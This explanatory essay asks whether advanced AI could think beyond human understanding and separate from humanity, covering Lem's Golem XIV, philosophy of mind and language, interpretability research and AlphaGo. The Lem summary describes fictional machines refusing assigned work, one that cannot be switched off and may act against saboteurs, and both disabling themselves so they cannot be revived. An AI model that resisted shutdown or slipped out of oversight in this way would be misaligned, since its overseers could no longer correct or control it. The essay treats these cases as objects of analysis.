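# Machine thought beyond human understanding, and machines going their own way

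## The idea, and how Lem's Golem XIV set it out

Two predictions about advanced artificial intelligence often appear together. One is that such systems will come to think in ways people cannot follow, and the other is that they will exist independently, apart from human civilisation. Both began as speculation among mathematicians, philosophers and novelists, when no machine could reason well enough to test either. Machines now prove theorems, supply chess grandmasters with new ideas and work together in large groups, so researchers can investigate parts of the speculation, though other parts remain as speculative as before.

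The fullest early statement of both predictions is *Golem XIV*, a work of science fiction by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. He published the first part in 1973 and the complete book in 1981. The lecture that contains most of the argument first appeared in August 1981, according to Telltale Books' bibliographic entry *Lecture XLIII*. The story, which appears in full in the English collection *Imaginary Magnitude*, takes the form of a scholarly edition, with a foreword by a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a hostile introduction by a Pentagon representative, rules for visitors, two lectures by a computer, and an afterword dated 2047.

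### A strategist that lost interest in strategy

In the story the United States wants a machine that can out-think any general. Its engineers cannot design such a mind, so they breed one. At night, when demand is low, a federal computer network runs through sixty-five generations of synthetic intelligences in barely ten years. The builders leave the machines free to think but fix their loyalties at a deeper level, much as evolution fixed the sexual urge beneath human reason. A professor named Eldon Patch warns that a clever enough machine could question every value its makers gave it, and could find an indirect way around any command it could not refuse. Officials ridicule him, a computer of "unimpeachable morals" passes its tests, and the programme goes ahead.

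Golem XIV is the last machine of its series. When officers bring it the annual plans for nuclear attack, it tells them it has no interest in Pentagon doctrine or America's position in the world, and it doesn't change its position when threatened with dismantling. Another prototype tells a congressional hearing that geopolitical problems are insignificant compared with ontological ones (problems about what exists and why) and recommends universal disarmament. A general then tries to assault it. By the foreword's estimate, the government has spent $276 billion on "a set of luminal philosophers" (luminal because they compute with light).

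MIT takes Golem in, and for several years it lectures to invited guests. At first its hosts speak of its daily "escapes", when its remarks suddenly become much harder in the middle of a conversation and the humans can no longer follow. Golem learns to hold back, like a trained elephant that takes care not to injure the people it plays with. It has no trouble understanding people, and can build a model of the person in front of it and predict what that person will say a good while later. Most of what Golem says never reaches the general public, some because it requires specialist knowledge and some because nobody alive could understand it.

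Golem tells its audience that it took the one step that separates it from people and then stopped, though it could have gone further. It says they understand it a little only because it stopped. Consideration for them is a minor reason for stopping. Golem can still ascend by several routes, but taking one would rule out the others, and it could not return.

Honest Annie, the machine the Pentagon built after Golem as its last hope, did not stop. Her nickname is short for "annihilator". After nine months of instruction, she ceased to answer anyone. Golem believes that Annie once resembled it, saw the way up and took it without noticing that there was no way back. Golem can exchange something with Annie, though not in any human language, and finds the results disappointing because it stands to her roughly as people stand to Golem. Annie also generates her own power by thinking, so nobody can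 switch her off. When a group of saboteurs plots against Golem, their attempts keep failing. The afterword's writer suspects that Annie is responsible, since she ignores people until they become a nuisance, as a person at a desk ignores flies.

A few hours after Lecture XLIII, Golem's last, both machines draw extra power for a few minutes and then none. Neither speaks again. A month later specialists open them up and find damage that most of them think was done deliberately, to prevent anyone from reviving the machines. The afterword's author never learns whether the two minds went somewhere or died in the attempt.

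### The argument inside the fiction

Lecture XLIII contains Golem's reasons for expecting silence between unequal minds. Without the imagery, they run roughly like this:

1. One creature understands another only as far as it can find a counterpart in its own life.
2. Intelligence does not rise smoothly. Between one level and the next lies a "zone of silence", where the old way of thinking has failed and the new one does not yet work.
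3. A mind below such a zone cannot work out what lies above it, because it can describe itself only in the terms available at its own level.
4. Once the gap is wide enough, anything the higher mind puts into the lower mind's terms loses what mattered in it, so the higher mind stops trying.

Golem supports the first step with the example of chimpanzees that have learned sign language. A human being can present himself to them as a keeper, a runner, a dancer or a father, but not as a priest or a mathematician. A chimpanzee may see a hermit living on top of a pillar, but no sequence of signs will explain to it why anyone would choose to put up with the discomfort.

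Golem compares crossing the zones to a balloon climbing through layers of cloud, vanishing into each and coming out larger. Natural selection cannot carry a species through, because the animals halfway across would be helpless and die. A machine can attempt the crossing by dividing itself into a part that is rebuilt and a part that does the rebuilding. The attempt is a gamble, and Golem thinks its predecessor, Golem XIII, which the factory rejected as schizophrenic, got stuck in a zone.

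The third step uses the logician Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements that can't be proved from those axioms. Golem sees the same predicament in minds, which can't understand the level above them because the means of understanding it exist only at that level.

Golem has a partial way around the fourth step. A higher mind can hold the lower mind's picture of the world alongside its own and speak through that picture, which is why the lectures are full of parables. Golem does not expect much from this, and remarks that nobody can play a symphony on a comb. *To Hear the Other*, a literary study of Lem, notes that Golem adapts its manner to its human audience but the lecture halls still gradually empty.

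The chimpanzees are the argument's only real-world example, and they show a limit only on chimpanzees. Lem invented the zones, and Golem admits that it does not know why minds should come in layers at all. Gödel's theorem concerns proof inside one fixed system. Mathematicians can step outside such a system and, if it is consistent, see that the statement it cannot prove is true, so the theorem does not by itself limit what a person could come to understand. An example in the afterword even works against Golem. The afterword's author observes that alchemists who received a textbook of quantum mechanics would not have built bombs or reactors, because the new knowledge would have fitted nothing they knew. That is surely right, but physicists with the same kind of brain later worked out quantum mechanics for themselves, after several centuries of further study and without crossing a zone of silence.

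Golem concedes that people can "learn without limit, but only in a human way". Philosophers disagree about whether being able to learn "only in a human way" puts anything beyond human understanding.

Fiction is also limited on this subject by its human authors. A human wrote every line Golem speaks, so the lectures contain only thoughts a human could have. Lem leaves gaps for whatever lies beyond them. Some of Golem's utterances are unpublishable, and Golem never delivers a planned third part on the nature of the world. Elsewhere in the same collection, Lem comes about as close to an example as an author could, with a joke entry on the "Golem paradox" in a mock encyclopedia from the future. Most of the entry is a string of symbols that no language or logic can render, and the paradox exists for humans but not for Golem.

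In comments on the book, Lem said that most of Golem's opinions were his own, though expressed with more emphasis and pathos than he would have used. He did not share Golem's view that human emotion is redundant. He also asked readers to treat the machine's parting from humanity, the part of the story that most resembles a forecast, as tongue-in-cheek.

Other writers took up the idea both before and after Lem. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted in a 1993 essay that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that existing models of the future would break down at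 that point. In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a man falls in love with a talking operating system. She and other operating systems begin to converse without words, then leave together, on affectionate terms with the people they leave behind.

### Two claims that come apart

The incomprehensibility claim is that advanced AI will have thoughts people cannot understand. The separation claim is that it will pursue its own course, apart from human civilisation. *Golem XIV* and *Her* combine the two, and Lem links them through the idea that a mind that cannot convey what matters most to it has less reason to keep talking. This is psychologically plausible, if psychology applies to such a mind, but neither claim follows from the other.

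Whether people can understand a machine's thinking is a separate question from whether it will keep doing the work they gave it. Suppose a computer manages a city's water. It might supply the city for fifty years even though no engineer can follow how it chooses which valves to open. Or it might explain every decision in plain English, then explain just as clearly that it has come to prefer number theory and will soon leave the job.

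Lem's story has cases of both kinds. The officers who heard Golem refuse to plan a nuclear war understood the refusal, and the general who attacked the other prototype had understood it too. During its years at MIT, Golem kept lecturing even though its hosts could not follow much of its thinking.

Evidence for one claim is therefore not, by itself, evidence for the other. The fact that nobody can understand how a machine works does not show that it wants to go its own way. In practice the two are connected, because people who cannot follow a machine's thinking get no warning before it does. The Pentagon's spokesman complains that Golem turned itself from a tool into an independent power without telling anyone. Golem defends itself before a committee of Congress by saying that Daedalus did not tell King Minos everything he knew about feathers and wax either.

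### Five ways of not understanding

When people say that nobody understands what a machine is thinking, they may be describing any of five situations. These situations need different remedies, and only one of the five situations would have troubled Golem.

A thought is *unread* if people could follow it but have not looked. For example, most people who install software agree to several thousand words of legal conditions without opening them, though the conditions are in ordinary language and a patient customer could read them in an evening. Machines produce text far faster than anyone reads it, so much of their thinking can stay unread simply because of its volume. More readers would help, as would better ways of choosing what to read.

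Other thoughts are in a form people can't read. A machine carries an *untranslated* thought in numbers, not words, though the content may be entirely ordinary. In the same way, the groove of a vinyl record may hold a simple song, but nobody can hum it by looking at the groove. Until someone builds the equivalent of a record player for such a thought, nobody can tell whether its content is strange or dull. The mock encyclopedia in Lem's collection also had to be translated. Its computers wrote the first version in a language that nobody yet speaks, and eighty more machines had to put it into a present-day one.

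Some reasoning is clear at every step but too long or intricate for a person to take in as a whole. Such reasoning is called *unsurveyable*. A complicated tax form is a small example. Line 31 is the smaller of line 14 and line 22, line 32 is a fifth of line 31, and after sixty such lines the taxpayer has a total they can check but couldn't explain. People can still verify unsurveyable reasoning, which puts them in a better position than with a thought they cannot read at all. But they may have no idea why the result is true, and may be unable to use the idea anywhere else.

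An *unlearned* thought uses a concept that people lack but could acquire. A newcomer to football sees the same players as everyone else in the stadium but cannot see that one of them is offside until someone spends ten minutes explaining the rule. The alchemists' trouble with quantum mechanics was of this kind, though they would have needed years of lessons. Lem makes the same point more lightly in his encyclopedia. Its linguists hold that languages develop by shrinking whole sentences into single words, such as "drive-in" for a business that serves customers in their cars. A visitor from 1800 would not know the word but could learn it from one sentence of explanation. In the encyclopedia's future, the verb "to wonderstand" condenses whole paragraphs of astronomy and foreign policy, so it would take longer to explain.

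Last, a thought is *unlearnable* if it uses a concept that no human could acquire, even with the best teacher and unlimited time. Nobody can give an example, because explaining the concept to a person would show that people can learn it. A dog offers the closest everyday comparison. It can learn that a certain coat means its owner is going out, and what time she comes back, but no training will teach it that she goes out because of a mortgage. Whether any concept is similarly beyond humans is an open question, and Golem used the chimpanzees to suggest that some are.

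Only unlearnable thoughts would make the incomprehensibility claim true for everyone and permanently. The weaker situations can still matter a great deal. If a hospital must decide tonight whether to follow a machine's advice, it doesn't help that its doctors could have understood the reasons after a three-year course. One piece of reasoning can also be in several of these situations at once. For example, a long calculation in a network's internal numbers might be untranslated and unsurveyable, and also use an unlearned concept.

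The five can look alike from the outside, so a person who can't understand a machine's working can't tell from that alone which of the five is involved. To find out, someone has to try the remedies: read more of the working, translate it, break it into parts, or take lessons.

### What is inside the machines

Lem's scientists know Golem's structure only imperfectly, because it has rebuilt itself so often. Engineers who work on present-day AI, by contrast, can print out every number in the system, but they mostly cannot say what the numbers stand for.

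Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a program made of very many simple units, arranged in layers, which pass numbers forward from one layer to the next. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed amounts called weights, adds up the results along with a constant of its own, and applies a simple rule to the total. In one common version the rule replaces negative totals with zero. For a unit with two inputs this comes to:

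activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, w₁ and w₂ are the weights, and b is the constant. With inputs of 2 and 3, weights of 0.5 and 1, and a constant of −1, the total is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3, so the unit outputs 3. If the second weight were −1, the total would be −3 and the unit would output 0.

An activation is a number the network computes while it processes an input. Activations change with each input, while the weights stay fixed after training. During training, a computer shows the network a huge number of examples and repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the network's errors. Large networks have many billions of weights, and nobody chooses them individually, so any concepts a network uses are ones that training happened to produce. These concepts may match human ones or divide things up differently, and the weights have no labels to show what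 they represent.

A language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text. Given a passage, it computes which word or word fragment is likely to come next, adds one, and runs again on the longer passage. Further training turns such a model into an assistant that answers questions, or into an agent that can also act by running programs, searching the web or sending messages to other agents.

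Many recent language models are reasoning models, which write out working for themselves before they answer or act. This text is called a chain of thought. Asked for 17 times 24, a model might first write that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, then answer 408. The model reads the text back as it goes, so it can use it as a notepad, and people can read it too. But the text may not fully match the computation that produces the answer, because a lot happens in the model's activations between one written word and the next.

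Interpretability research tries to explain what a network's internal states represent and do. A researcher might look for a pattern of activations that appears whenever a text is about Paris, then alter the pattern and see whether the model starts to write about another city. In terms of the five senses, interpretability mainly tries to translate what is untranslated, and it sometimes finds something unlearned.

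Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend or value. This is different from making the system capable or comprehensible, because a machine that is not very capable can still pursue the wrong goal, and a trustworthy one might be impossible to understand. But it is easier for people to check what a system is pursuing if they can read its thinking. Otherwise they must judge it by its behaviour in tests, as Lem's officials did when they took a machine's good results as an answer to Professor Patch.

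## Whether any thought could be beyond every human

Nobody can give an example of an unlearnable thought, so philosophers have to argue about such thoughts indirectly. Their dispute is about missing concepts, not missing evidence. Thomas Hofweber (2018), in *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation*, illustrates the difference with dinosaurs. The number of *T. rex* was either odd or even, and nobody will ever find out which, but anyone can understand the question. People could not even ask about a fact beyond human thought.

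### What simpler minds cannot think

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the best-known argument for such facts in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He asks readers to consider people whose mental age stays at nine throughout their lives, and reasons roughly as follows:

1. Some truths, such as the general theory of relativity, are ones that these people can never understand, though other people do.
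2. The truths would still hold if nobody cleverer than a nine-year-old had ever lived.
3. There could be beings whose minds exceed ours by as much as ours exceed those of the nine-year-olds.
4. So there may be truths that we could never understand, whether or not such beings exist.

Other writers compare people with animals. In a 2017 post on Oxford University Press's blog, Hofweber observes that a squirrel cannot represent the fact that Greece is in an economic crisis, and asks why gods or aliens might not look down on people as people look down on the squirrel. Nagel's nine-year-olds make a better comparison, because they can talk, read and go to school and still cannot understand relativity. A squirrel has no language, so a sceptic can say that language makes the difference and that people already have it.

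If facts like this exist, it seems odd that nobody ever runs into one. Hofweber suggests an explanation in a post for the Blog of the APA, *Ineffable Facts, Deep Ignorance, and the Sub-Algebra Hypothesis, Part 2* (2017). Adding, subtracting or multiplying whole numbers always gives another whole number, so someone who did nothing else would never come across a half. Human thought may be closed in a similar way. People may be able to represent the cause of any event they can represent, and the explanation of any fact they can represent. Ordinary inquiry would then never lead them to a fact they couldn't represent. The suggestion is consistent, but it also means ordinary inquiry could never turn up evidence for the hidden facts.

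Nagel's opponents usually attack the idea of an inconceivable thing. Saying that such a thing might exist requires general concepts like "exists" and "is true", and they hold that these concepts apply only to the kinds of thing people can conceive of. The sentence "something exists that we could never conceive of" would then have no clear meaning. Nagel answers by supposing that the nine-year-olds are the only people in the world, and that one of them wonders whether some things are beyond them all. A philosopher who told him that his question was meaningless would be wrong, because relativity would be one of those things.

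Terence Rajivan Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, thinks Nagel explains why his view is natural but doesn't address other philosophers' reasons for departing from it. Edward reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a game in which one player resigns. The adults explain that the other player could have forced checkmate in four moves and show this on the board, but the child cannot follow. Tests then show that the child will never follow such explanations except in fairly simple positions. The child has every concept the explanation uses, including king, move and checkmate, and still cannot understand it. Superior beings might likewise explain something to people using only human concepts, and people might fail to understand.

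The child cannot take in the whole checkmate at once. If the losing side has five legal replies at each of its three turns, there are 125 lines of play, and a patient child could check them one at a time with pencil and paper. The child would then know that the checkmate was forced but still not see how the attack worked. So Edward has made a permanent limit on understanding plausible without identifying a concept that anyone is unable to learn.

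Edward also shows how much depends on who counts as "us". In Nagel's usage, a person whose mind improved dramatically enough to grasp something we cannot conceive of would no longer be one of us. Anyone who counts people with surgically enlarged memories as human can therefore agree with Nagel about today's brains and still deny that anything is beyond human understanding.

### Limits built into a mind

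A different argument starts from the structure that every mind must have. In *The Modularity of Mind*, the American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) uses the term "epistemic boundedness" for the idea that the human mind's constitution limits which problems people can solve, and so what they can know. He argues that a learner tests hypotheses against evidence, but can test only the hypotheses it is able to frame. Its inborn equipment determines which concepts it can acquire, and so which hypotheses it can frame. If the truth about some subject lies outside that range, more evidence won't help, just as trying every four-digit number won't open a lock whose code contains a letter.

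The usual reply is that people borrow concepts. A patient who couldn't tell one blood disease from another can still worry that she has leukaemia, because her doctors know the difference and she relies on them. Scientists similarly rely on instruments to track magnetic fields that no human sense detects. If people can acquire a concept by deferring to whoever or whatever can apply it, their inborn abilities don't set a fixed limit on what they can think about.

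This argument works well against a limit on what people can talk about, but less well against a limit on what they can understand. Suppose a machine sorted proteins into "flum" and "not flum", and the flum ones always made good drugs. Chemists could learn to use the word within a week. They could look up whether a protein was flum, publish papers on flum proteins and make money from them, without any idea what the proteins had in common.

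In 1989 the British philosopher Colin McGinn proposed that humans can never understand whatever property of the brain gives rise to consciousness. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property. People know their own experiences through introspection, which reveals nothing about brain tissue. They know the brain through the senses, which reveal only things laid out in space. Scientists also infer things they can't observe, but McGinn thinks inferences from spatial observations lead only to more concepts of the same general sort. On his view, the link between brain and experience is entirely natural, and a differently built mind might easily understand it.

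The weak point in McGinn's argument is his restriction on inference. Physicists used pointers, lenses and photographic plates to infer curved spacetime and quantum states, which don't much resemble anything anyone has seen. Nagel (1998) describes his own position as close to McGinn's "but without his pessimism". He takes the failure to explain consciousness as a sign that present concepts are inadequate. He hopes for a way of conceiving of the physical brain that would let people see it as having the experience of tasting chocolate, though he admits that this is currently inconceivable.

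McGinn and Nagel both consider the long failure to explain consciousness, which could mean that humans can't learn the concept they need or that they haven't learned it yet. Physicists before quantum mechanics would have had much the same trouble telling which was true of the concepts they lacked.

### Bigger brains

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram asks what a mind with 100 trillion neurons might be capable of. By his figures, a cat has about 100 million neurons and apparently no language that combines words into sentences, while a person has about 100 billion and does have such a language.

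Wolfram's answer depends on an idea he calls computational irreducibility. For many processes, the only general way to learn what will happen is to go through every step. Such processes still always contain some regularities that allow a brain to skip ahead. A sailor knows when the tide will turn, for example, even though nobody can work out where each drop of a breaking wave will land. He thinks of concepts as markers for these regularities. Human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, whereas a present-day neural network can easily contain millions of clusters of activity that function somewhat like concepts, most of which have no matching word.

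A larger brain could presumably keep track of more regularities and hold more in working memory than the five to seven items an adult can hold. It might then build abstractions that people can't reach. Wolfram compares a person around such a brain to a dog that hears a conversation about philosophy and catches only an occasional "sit" or "fetch". He expects the larger mind could at least produce a rough version of its thoughts, like the explanations people give five-year-olds.

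Wolfram's own experience partly suggests the opposite. After decades of designing a programming language full of abstract constructions, he finds that most higher abstractions don't seem different in kind once a person understands them. People reach them one level at a time, often after months or years of getting used to particular cases. Some that once seemed abstruse now take only education to understand. He does suspect that a few things are out of reach, such as combinators, a notation from mathematical logic in which even addition becomes a string of abstract symbols with no familiar meaning. But he suspects they are out of reach for every brain-like system, including bigger brains.

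Wolfram's essay on image generators, *Generative AI Space and the Mental Imagery of Alien Minds*, illustrates how little human words cover. The generator represents "a cat in a party hat" as a point in a space with 2,304 dimensions. Close to that point it produces recognisable cats. Further away the cats become strange, then dissolve into patterns. Wolfram estimates that a region like the cat's takes up about 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ of the whole space, and he calls the expanse between such regions "interconcept space". Anyone can look at the pictures from interconcept space and could name one if there were a reason to, though mostly there isn't. The size of a region without words is little evidence of whether it contains anything worth thinking.

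### Could there be an untranslatable language?

All of these arguments assume that the idea of a thought beyond human concepts makes sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the American philosopher Donald Davidson denied that people could make sense of it. He was attacking a view then popular among philosophers and historians of science, that different cultures or periods organise experience through systems of concepts that cannot be translated into one another.

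Davidson treats having a system of concepts as going together with having a language, so a wholly alien system would need a language that nobody could translate into ours. He then argues:

1. To recognise sounds or marks as language, an observer must credit whoever makes them with detailed beliefs and intentions, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without translating.
2. Someone might look for a test that avoids translation, and count a set of sentences as a conceptual scheme if it fits reality, or fits all possible experience.
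3. Fitting all possible experience is just being true, so an alien scheme would be one that was "largely true but not translatable".
4. People have no understanding of truth, as applied to a language, that is independent of translation. The test therefore fails.

Davidson supports the last claim by citing the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, who held that an adequate theory of truth for a language must yield, for each of its sentences, a statement of what it takes for that sentence to be true. One such statement for German is that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The second half of this statement translates the German sentence into English, so nobody could write that half for an untranslatable language.

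Davidson also considers whether a chain of translations could get around this. Perhaps English speakers can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but Plutonian can't be translated into English. He asks how the English speakers would know that the Saturnian was translating Plutonian. If the Saturnian seemed to tell them so, they would have reason to wonder whether they had understood Saturnian.

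Davidson deals separately with languages that are only partly untranslatable. If a friend points at a ketch and calls it a yawl, which is a similar two-masted sailing boat, the friend may have mistaken the boat or may use the word "yawl" differently. To decide which, the listener has to assume that the friend is right about most other things, such as that there is a boat and that it is on the water. Interpretation always needs this background of agreement. He concludes that nobody could be in a position to judge that another being's concepts or beliefs were *radically* different from their own. He adds that it would be equally wrong to announce that all speakers share a single conceptual scheme.

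The example of the nine-year-olds is also a problem for Davidson's argument. They could apply it to their own language instead of ours, and conclude that they could never be in a position to recognise thoughts radically unlike their own. That may be true, but physicists would still have those thoughts. The argument supports a limit on what people could recognise much better than it supports a limit on which thoughts exist.

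Edward gives Davidson a way to accept that much. A truth might be translatable into English and still be too hard for any English speaker to follow, as the explanation of the checkmate was too hard for the child. Davidson can then say that every truth is expressible in our language, even if we may never understand some of them.

Davidson also allows for small gaps between languages. One language may have a word for a class of things that no expression in another picks out, provided that enough of the rest translates for people to notice the gap. Language models learn mainly from text that people wrote, and they talk with people all day, so wholesale untranslatability isn't a serious prospect for them. They might still have a few foreign concepts among thousands of familiar ones.

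### Deutsch and the clerk with a pencil

The British physicist David Deutsch has the most confident case against unlearnable thoughts. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can in principle understand anything that any being could understand. The argument draws on the theory of computation:

1. A universal computer is one that can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given a suitable program and enough time and memory.
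2. A brain is a physical system, its thinking is a kind of computation, and the human brain is universal in this sense.
3. A superior mind could therefore differ from a human one only in its program, its speed and its memory.
4. People can make up for a lack of speed and memory with tools, and they can acquire new programs by learning.

Deutsch concludes that no explanation is permanently out of reach, and compares the opposite belief to a belief in the supernatural. He answers the squirrel comparison by arguing that universality is a threshold, with no further threshold of that kind beyond it. Humans have already crossed it, so the step from squirrel to human gives no reason to expect another such step from human to something else.

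A clerk with a pencil, unlimited paper and a printout of a language model's weights could work out the model's next word by hand, since each step is only a multiplication, an addition or some other simple rule. For a model with 100 billion weights, each used once, a single word would take more than 30,000 years at ten seconds per multiplication. If the clerk lived long enough to finish, he would have carried out the whole computation himself without an error, yet he might have no idea why the model chose that word. If the text were in Hungarian and he didn't know the language, he wouldn't even know what it was about.

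So a person's ability to carry out any computation doesn't show that they can understand what each one is about. Wolfram similarly observes that people can have a computer run a process far too long for their brains and then look at the result, but they take in only certain features of it.

Deutsch would not accept the clerk as a counterexample, because he thinks a mind understands by creating explanations, not by following instructions. He would say that the clerk is running the wrong program, and that to understand, the clerk would have to learn what the model has learned rather than copy out its arithmetic. This is fair, but it depends on the claim that people can acquire any program by learning, which the theory of computation doesn't establish. The theory guarantees that a universal machine can run a program once somebody loads it, but nobody can load a program into a brain. Brains change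 through teaching and practice, and how much a person can learn that way is a question about psychology.

Memory is also a difficulty, because writing things down lets a person store more but perhaps not hold more in mind at once. If grasping some idea required holding forty things in mind together, a notebook would let the clerk look at each in turn but might never let him see how they fit. Deutsch could answer that future people will enlarge their working memory with implants. If they do, the disagreement with Nagel is again about who counts as human.

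Both camps also appeal to the success of science. Deutsch thinks it shows that human explanations have unlimited reach. David Wolpert, in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), argues that the features of mathematics and science that people usually praise as powerful are a "straight-jacket" and show how constrained human thought is. That success can't settle the question, because what people have understood doesn't show what they have missed. But people keep learning concepts that once looked hopeless, including some chess concepts that grandmasters learned from a machine. It is therefore reasonable to treat any particular strange thought as not yet learned, rather than unlearnable, until somebody has seriously tried to teach it.

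### Counting the thoughts a machine could have

Language models give this old dispute something to examine. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, ask whether models might use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. They call such a distinction a xeno-representation, from the Greek for "foreign", and define three collections:

- M contains every distinction that a particular model represents and uses.
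- H contains the members of M that people can adequately relate to concepts available to them, such as the difference between a true statement and a false one.
- X = M \ H, which means everything in M that is not in H. These are the xeno-representations.

The definition doesn't specify whether "available" means available today or available in principle. If it means available today, X includes concepts that nobody has learned, and a distinction moves from X to H when somebody learns it. If it means available in principle, X includes only concepts that no human could learn. Pierucci and colleagues use wording that fits the first reading in some places and the second in others, and they say they do not aim to declare anything permanently unknowable.

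So far, researchers who look inside models have found mostly familiar things, such as sentiment, refusal and the names of places. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why such a large universe has shown no sign of aliens. They suspect that the search methods are responsible. Many methods require a researcher to choose a human concept and then look for it in the activations, which favors finding human concepts. The suspicion is reasonable, but it explains only how researchers could have missed xeno-representations, not whether any exist.

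To show that there is room for them, the paper offers an argument from cardinality, the mathematical study of the sizes of sets. Take all the internal states that a network could be in at some point in its computation. A property is any way of dividing the states into those that have it and those that don't, so each property corresponds to a set of states. The argument goes:

1. A human description, whether in English, mathematics or computer code, is a finite string of symbols from a finite or countable alphabet.
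2. All such strings can go into one endless list: the first description, the second, the third and so on. Mathematicians call a collection countable if its members fit into a list like this.
3. If activations can take any value on a continuous scale, the network has infinitely many possible states.
4. By a theorem of the German mathematician Georg Cantor, the properties of infinitely many states do not fit into any such list.
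5. So some properties have no finite description.

Cantor's method explains the fourth step. Pick out an endless sequence of states, and make a table that records whether each state has the property that each description picks out. The top left corner might look like this:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description 1 | yes | no | no |
| Description 2 | no | no | yes |
| Description 3 | yes | yes | yes |
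| New property | no | yes | no |

Reversing each answer on the diagonal gives the new property. It differs from Description 1 on State 1, from Description 2 on State 2, and so on, so no description on the list can match it, even if the list is infinite.

This mathematics is correct, and it proves that no single language can describe every property. It doesn't identify a property that every language must leave out, because anyone can extend a language by naming a property it couldn't describe. The extended language will still be unable to describe some other properties.

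Real networks store numbers to limited precision, so they have finitely many states, and Pierucci and colleagues give a finite version. A network with N states has 2ᴺ properties, since each property either includes or excludes each state. A device with only 10 bits of memory has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. With 30 symbols (26 letters, a space and three punctuation marks), there are 30¹⁰⁰ possible descriptions of 100 characters, or about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷. Even if each described a different property, they would cover only about one property in 10¹⁶⁰.

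Strictly, though, every property of a finite system can be described, but some properties need much longer descriptions than others. Any property of the 10-bit device can be described completely by a list of 1,024 yes-or-no answers, one for each state, which would fit into 209 characters of a suitable code. For a large network, the complete list would be far too long to write out. Five thousand activations of 16 bits each have 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, a number with more than 24,000 digits, and each state would need its own answer.

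Neither version shows that X contains anything. A doorbell with 10 bits of memory also has 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, but no one thinks it has concepts beyond human understanding. Nearly all of those properties are arbitrary collections of states that play no part in anything the device does. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and count something as a representation only if it reliably tracks some regularity and plays a reproducible part in the model's computation or output.

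A stronger objection is that a trained network is itself finite, since its weights and program fit into a computer file. Any distinction the network uses therefore has a finite description: run this file on the input, stop at this layer, and check whether this combination of activations exceeds this threshold. No actual network uses properties that have no finite description, so the cardinality gap and the collection X do not overlap.

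This doesn't show that X is empty, because a person can have a complete description of a distinction and still not understand it. The clerk, for example, had a complete description of the model. But it means counting can't help, and only examining actual networks could reveal a xeno-representation.

For that search Pierucci and colleagues propose three empirical criteria:

- Researchers can find the same internal structure again and again across a defined range of contexts.
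- When they intervene on the structure, for example by strengthening or removing it, the model's computation or behaviour changes.
- The available methods of interpretation give only a weak or unstable account of what the structure means, while the structure itself remains stable.

The first two are demanding and sensible. The paper recommends comparing each intervention with a random change of the same size, and confirming any effect on data not used to find the structure. A structure that passed would be worth knowing about even if nobody could say what it meant. Safety tests check for behaviour people already have words for, such as deception or power-seeking, and might miss a distinction that influenced a model's actions but matched none of those words.

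The third criterion is much weaker evidence for anything alien, because interpretation can fail for several reasons. Methods that put activations into words are new and make mistakes, so they might have missed an ordinary meaning. Pierucci and colleagues warn that a structure with a clear causal role may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation. The structure might also involve a concept that a person could learn with some effort.

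The paper reports no xeno-representation in any model and describes its examples as hypothetical. The nearest real precedents it gives are artificial senses. An electronic nose registers a smell as a pattern of changes across several gas sensors, and a network trained on such patterns may learn useful distinctions that no language has words for. One of the more exotic hypothetical examples is a stable state halfway between the concept of love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

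One of the more plausible candidates is a feature that responds to a promise made in bad faith, a musical cadence that avoids the expected ending, a legal exception that changes how a rule should be read, a program whose output depends on a branch near its end, and a picture whose most prominent object turns out to be part of the background. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that "expectation violation" might only roughly describe what such a feature tracks. But a reader of those five cases already has some idea of the category, and would probably have a better one after fifty more. People learn many concepts from examples in this way. Researchers who found such a feature could show volunteers a few hundred inputs that activate it and a few hundred that don't, then test whether the volunteers could predict its response to new ones. If they succeeded, the concept would be one that people had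 simply not learned yet. If they failed after long practice, it might be a kind of concept people can't learn, or it might just be too complicated.

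## Chess concepts found in AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

Board games offer the most direct test so far of whether people can learn a machine's unfamiliar ideas, because the best programs are far stronger than any person and players can measure their own improvement. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators first took it for a mistake. Hassabis (2026), the head of DeepMind, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win.

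Google estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37. It gave the same estimate for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which won him that game, so humans can find even very rare moves. It is also hard to identify the concept behind a move, if there is one, from that move alone, so a proper test needs many positions that require the same idea.

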